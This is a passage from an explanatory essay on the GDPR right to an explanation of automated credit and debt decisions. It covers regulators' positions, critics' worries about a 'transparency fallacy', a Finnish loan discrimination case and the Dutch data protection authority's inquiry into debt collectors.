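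Courts and regulators have mostly held that a model's complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. The CJEU takes this position, as did the CFPB in 2022. A lender that can't explain its network is free to use a simpler model, though it may be less accurate. A lender can also truthfully answer many questions about a decision without understanding the network. For example, it can tell an applicant, with proof, whether correcting one entry would have changed the result.

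Other critics accept that companies can comply but doubt that complying would do much good. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive rights that they have neither the time nor the expertise to use. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents the AP surveyed didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene. A lender can also send a timely letter that clearly explains an unjust rule, and keep using the rule.

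Explaining a decision sometimes exposes the rule behind it. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man whose loan application a computer had rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could see what was wrong without any expertise, and his case started a wider debate about discrimination in credit scoring.

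People affected by automated decisions do not have to act alone. An association brought the complaint against Uber, and the regulator had powers that no driver has. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its investigation, presumably including a network's weights. This answers much of Edwards and Veale's worry about expertise, provided the authorities have enough staff who can use what they get.

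The GDPR has no routine test of whether an explanation is true. It requires companies to describe what they "actually applied", but a person who receives a plausible false account has no reason to go to court. CK noticed a problem only because D&B had given her a good score and the phone company had turned her down. If D&B had invented a bad score to match the refusal, she might never have suspected anything. Regular inspections, or proofs tied to published commitments, would catch more false explanations than individual complaints can.

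Compliance with even the simpler duties is far from universal. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), a Dutch newspaper report from October, describes the AP's investigation of 29 debt collection agencies. Some used AI and information from social media to estimate whether people could pay, and some made decisions with no human involved. The AP found that the agencies often didn't know which rules applied. It wants a "flesh and blood" employee who can answer for each important decision, and a clear explanation of how the algorithms are used. If the algorithm is a large network and the employee sees only its score, she can overrule it but will struggle to tell the debtor why the score was high.
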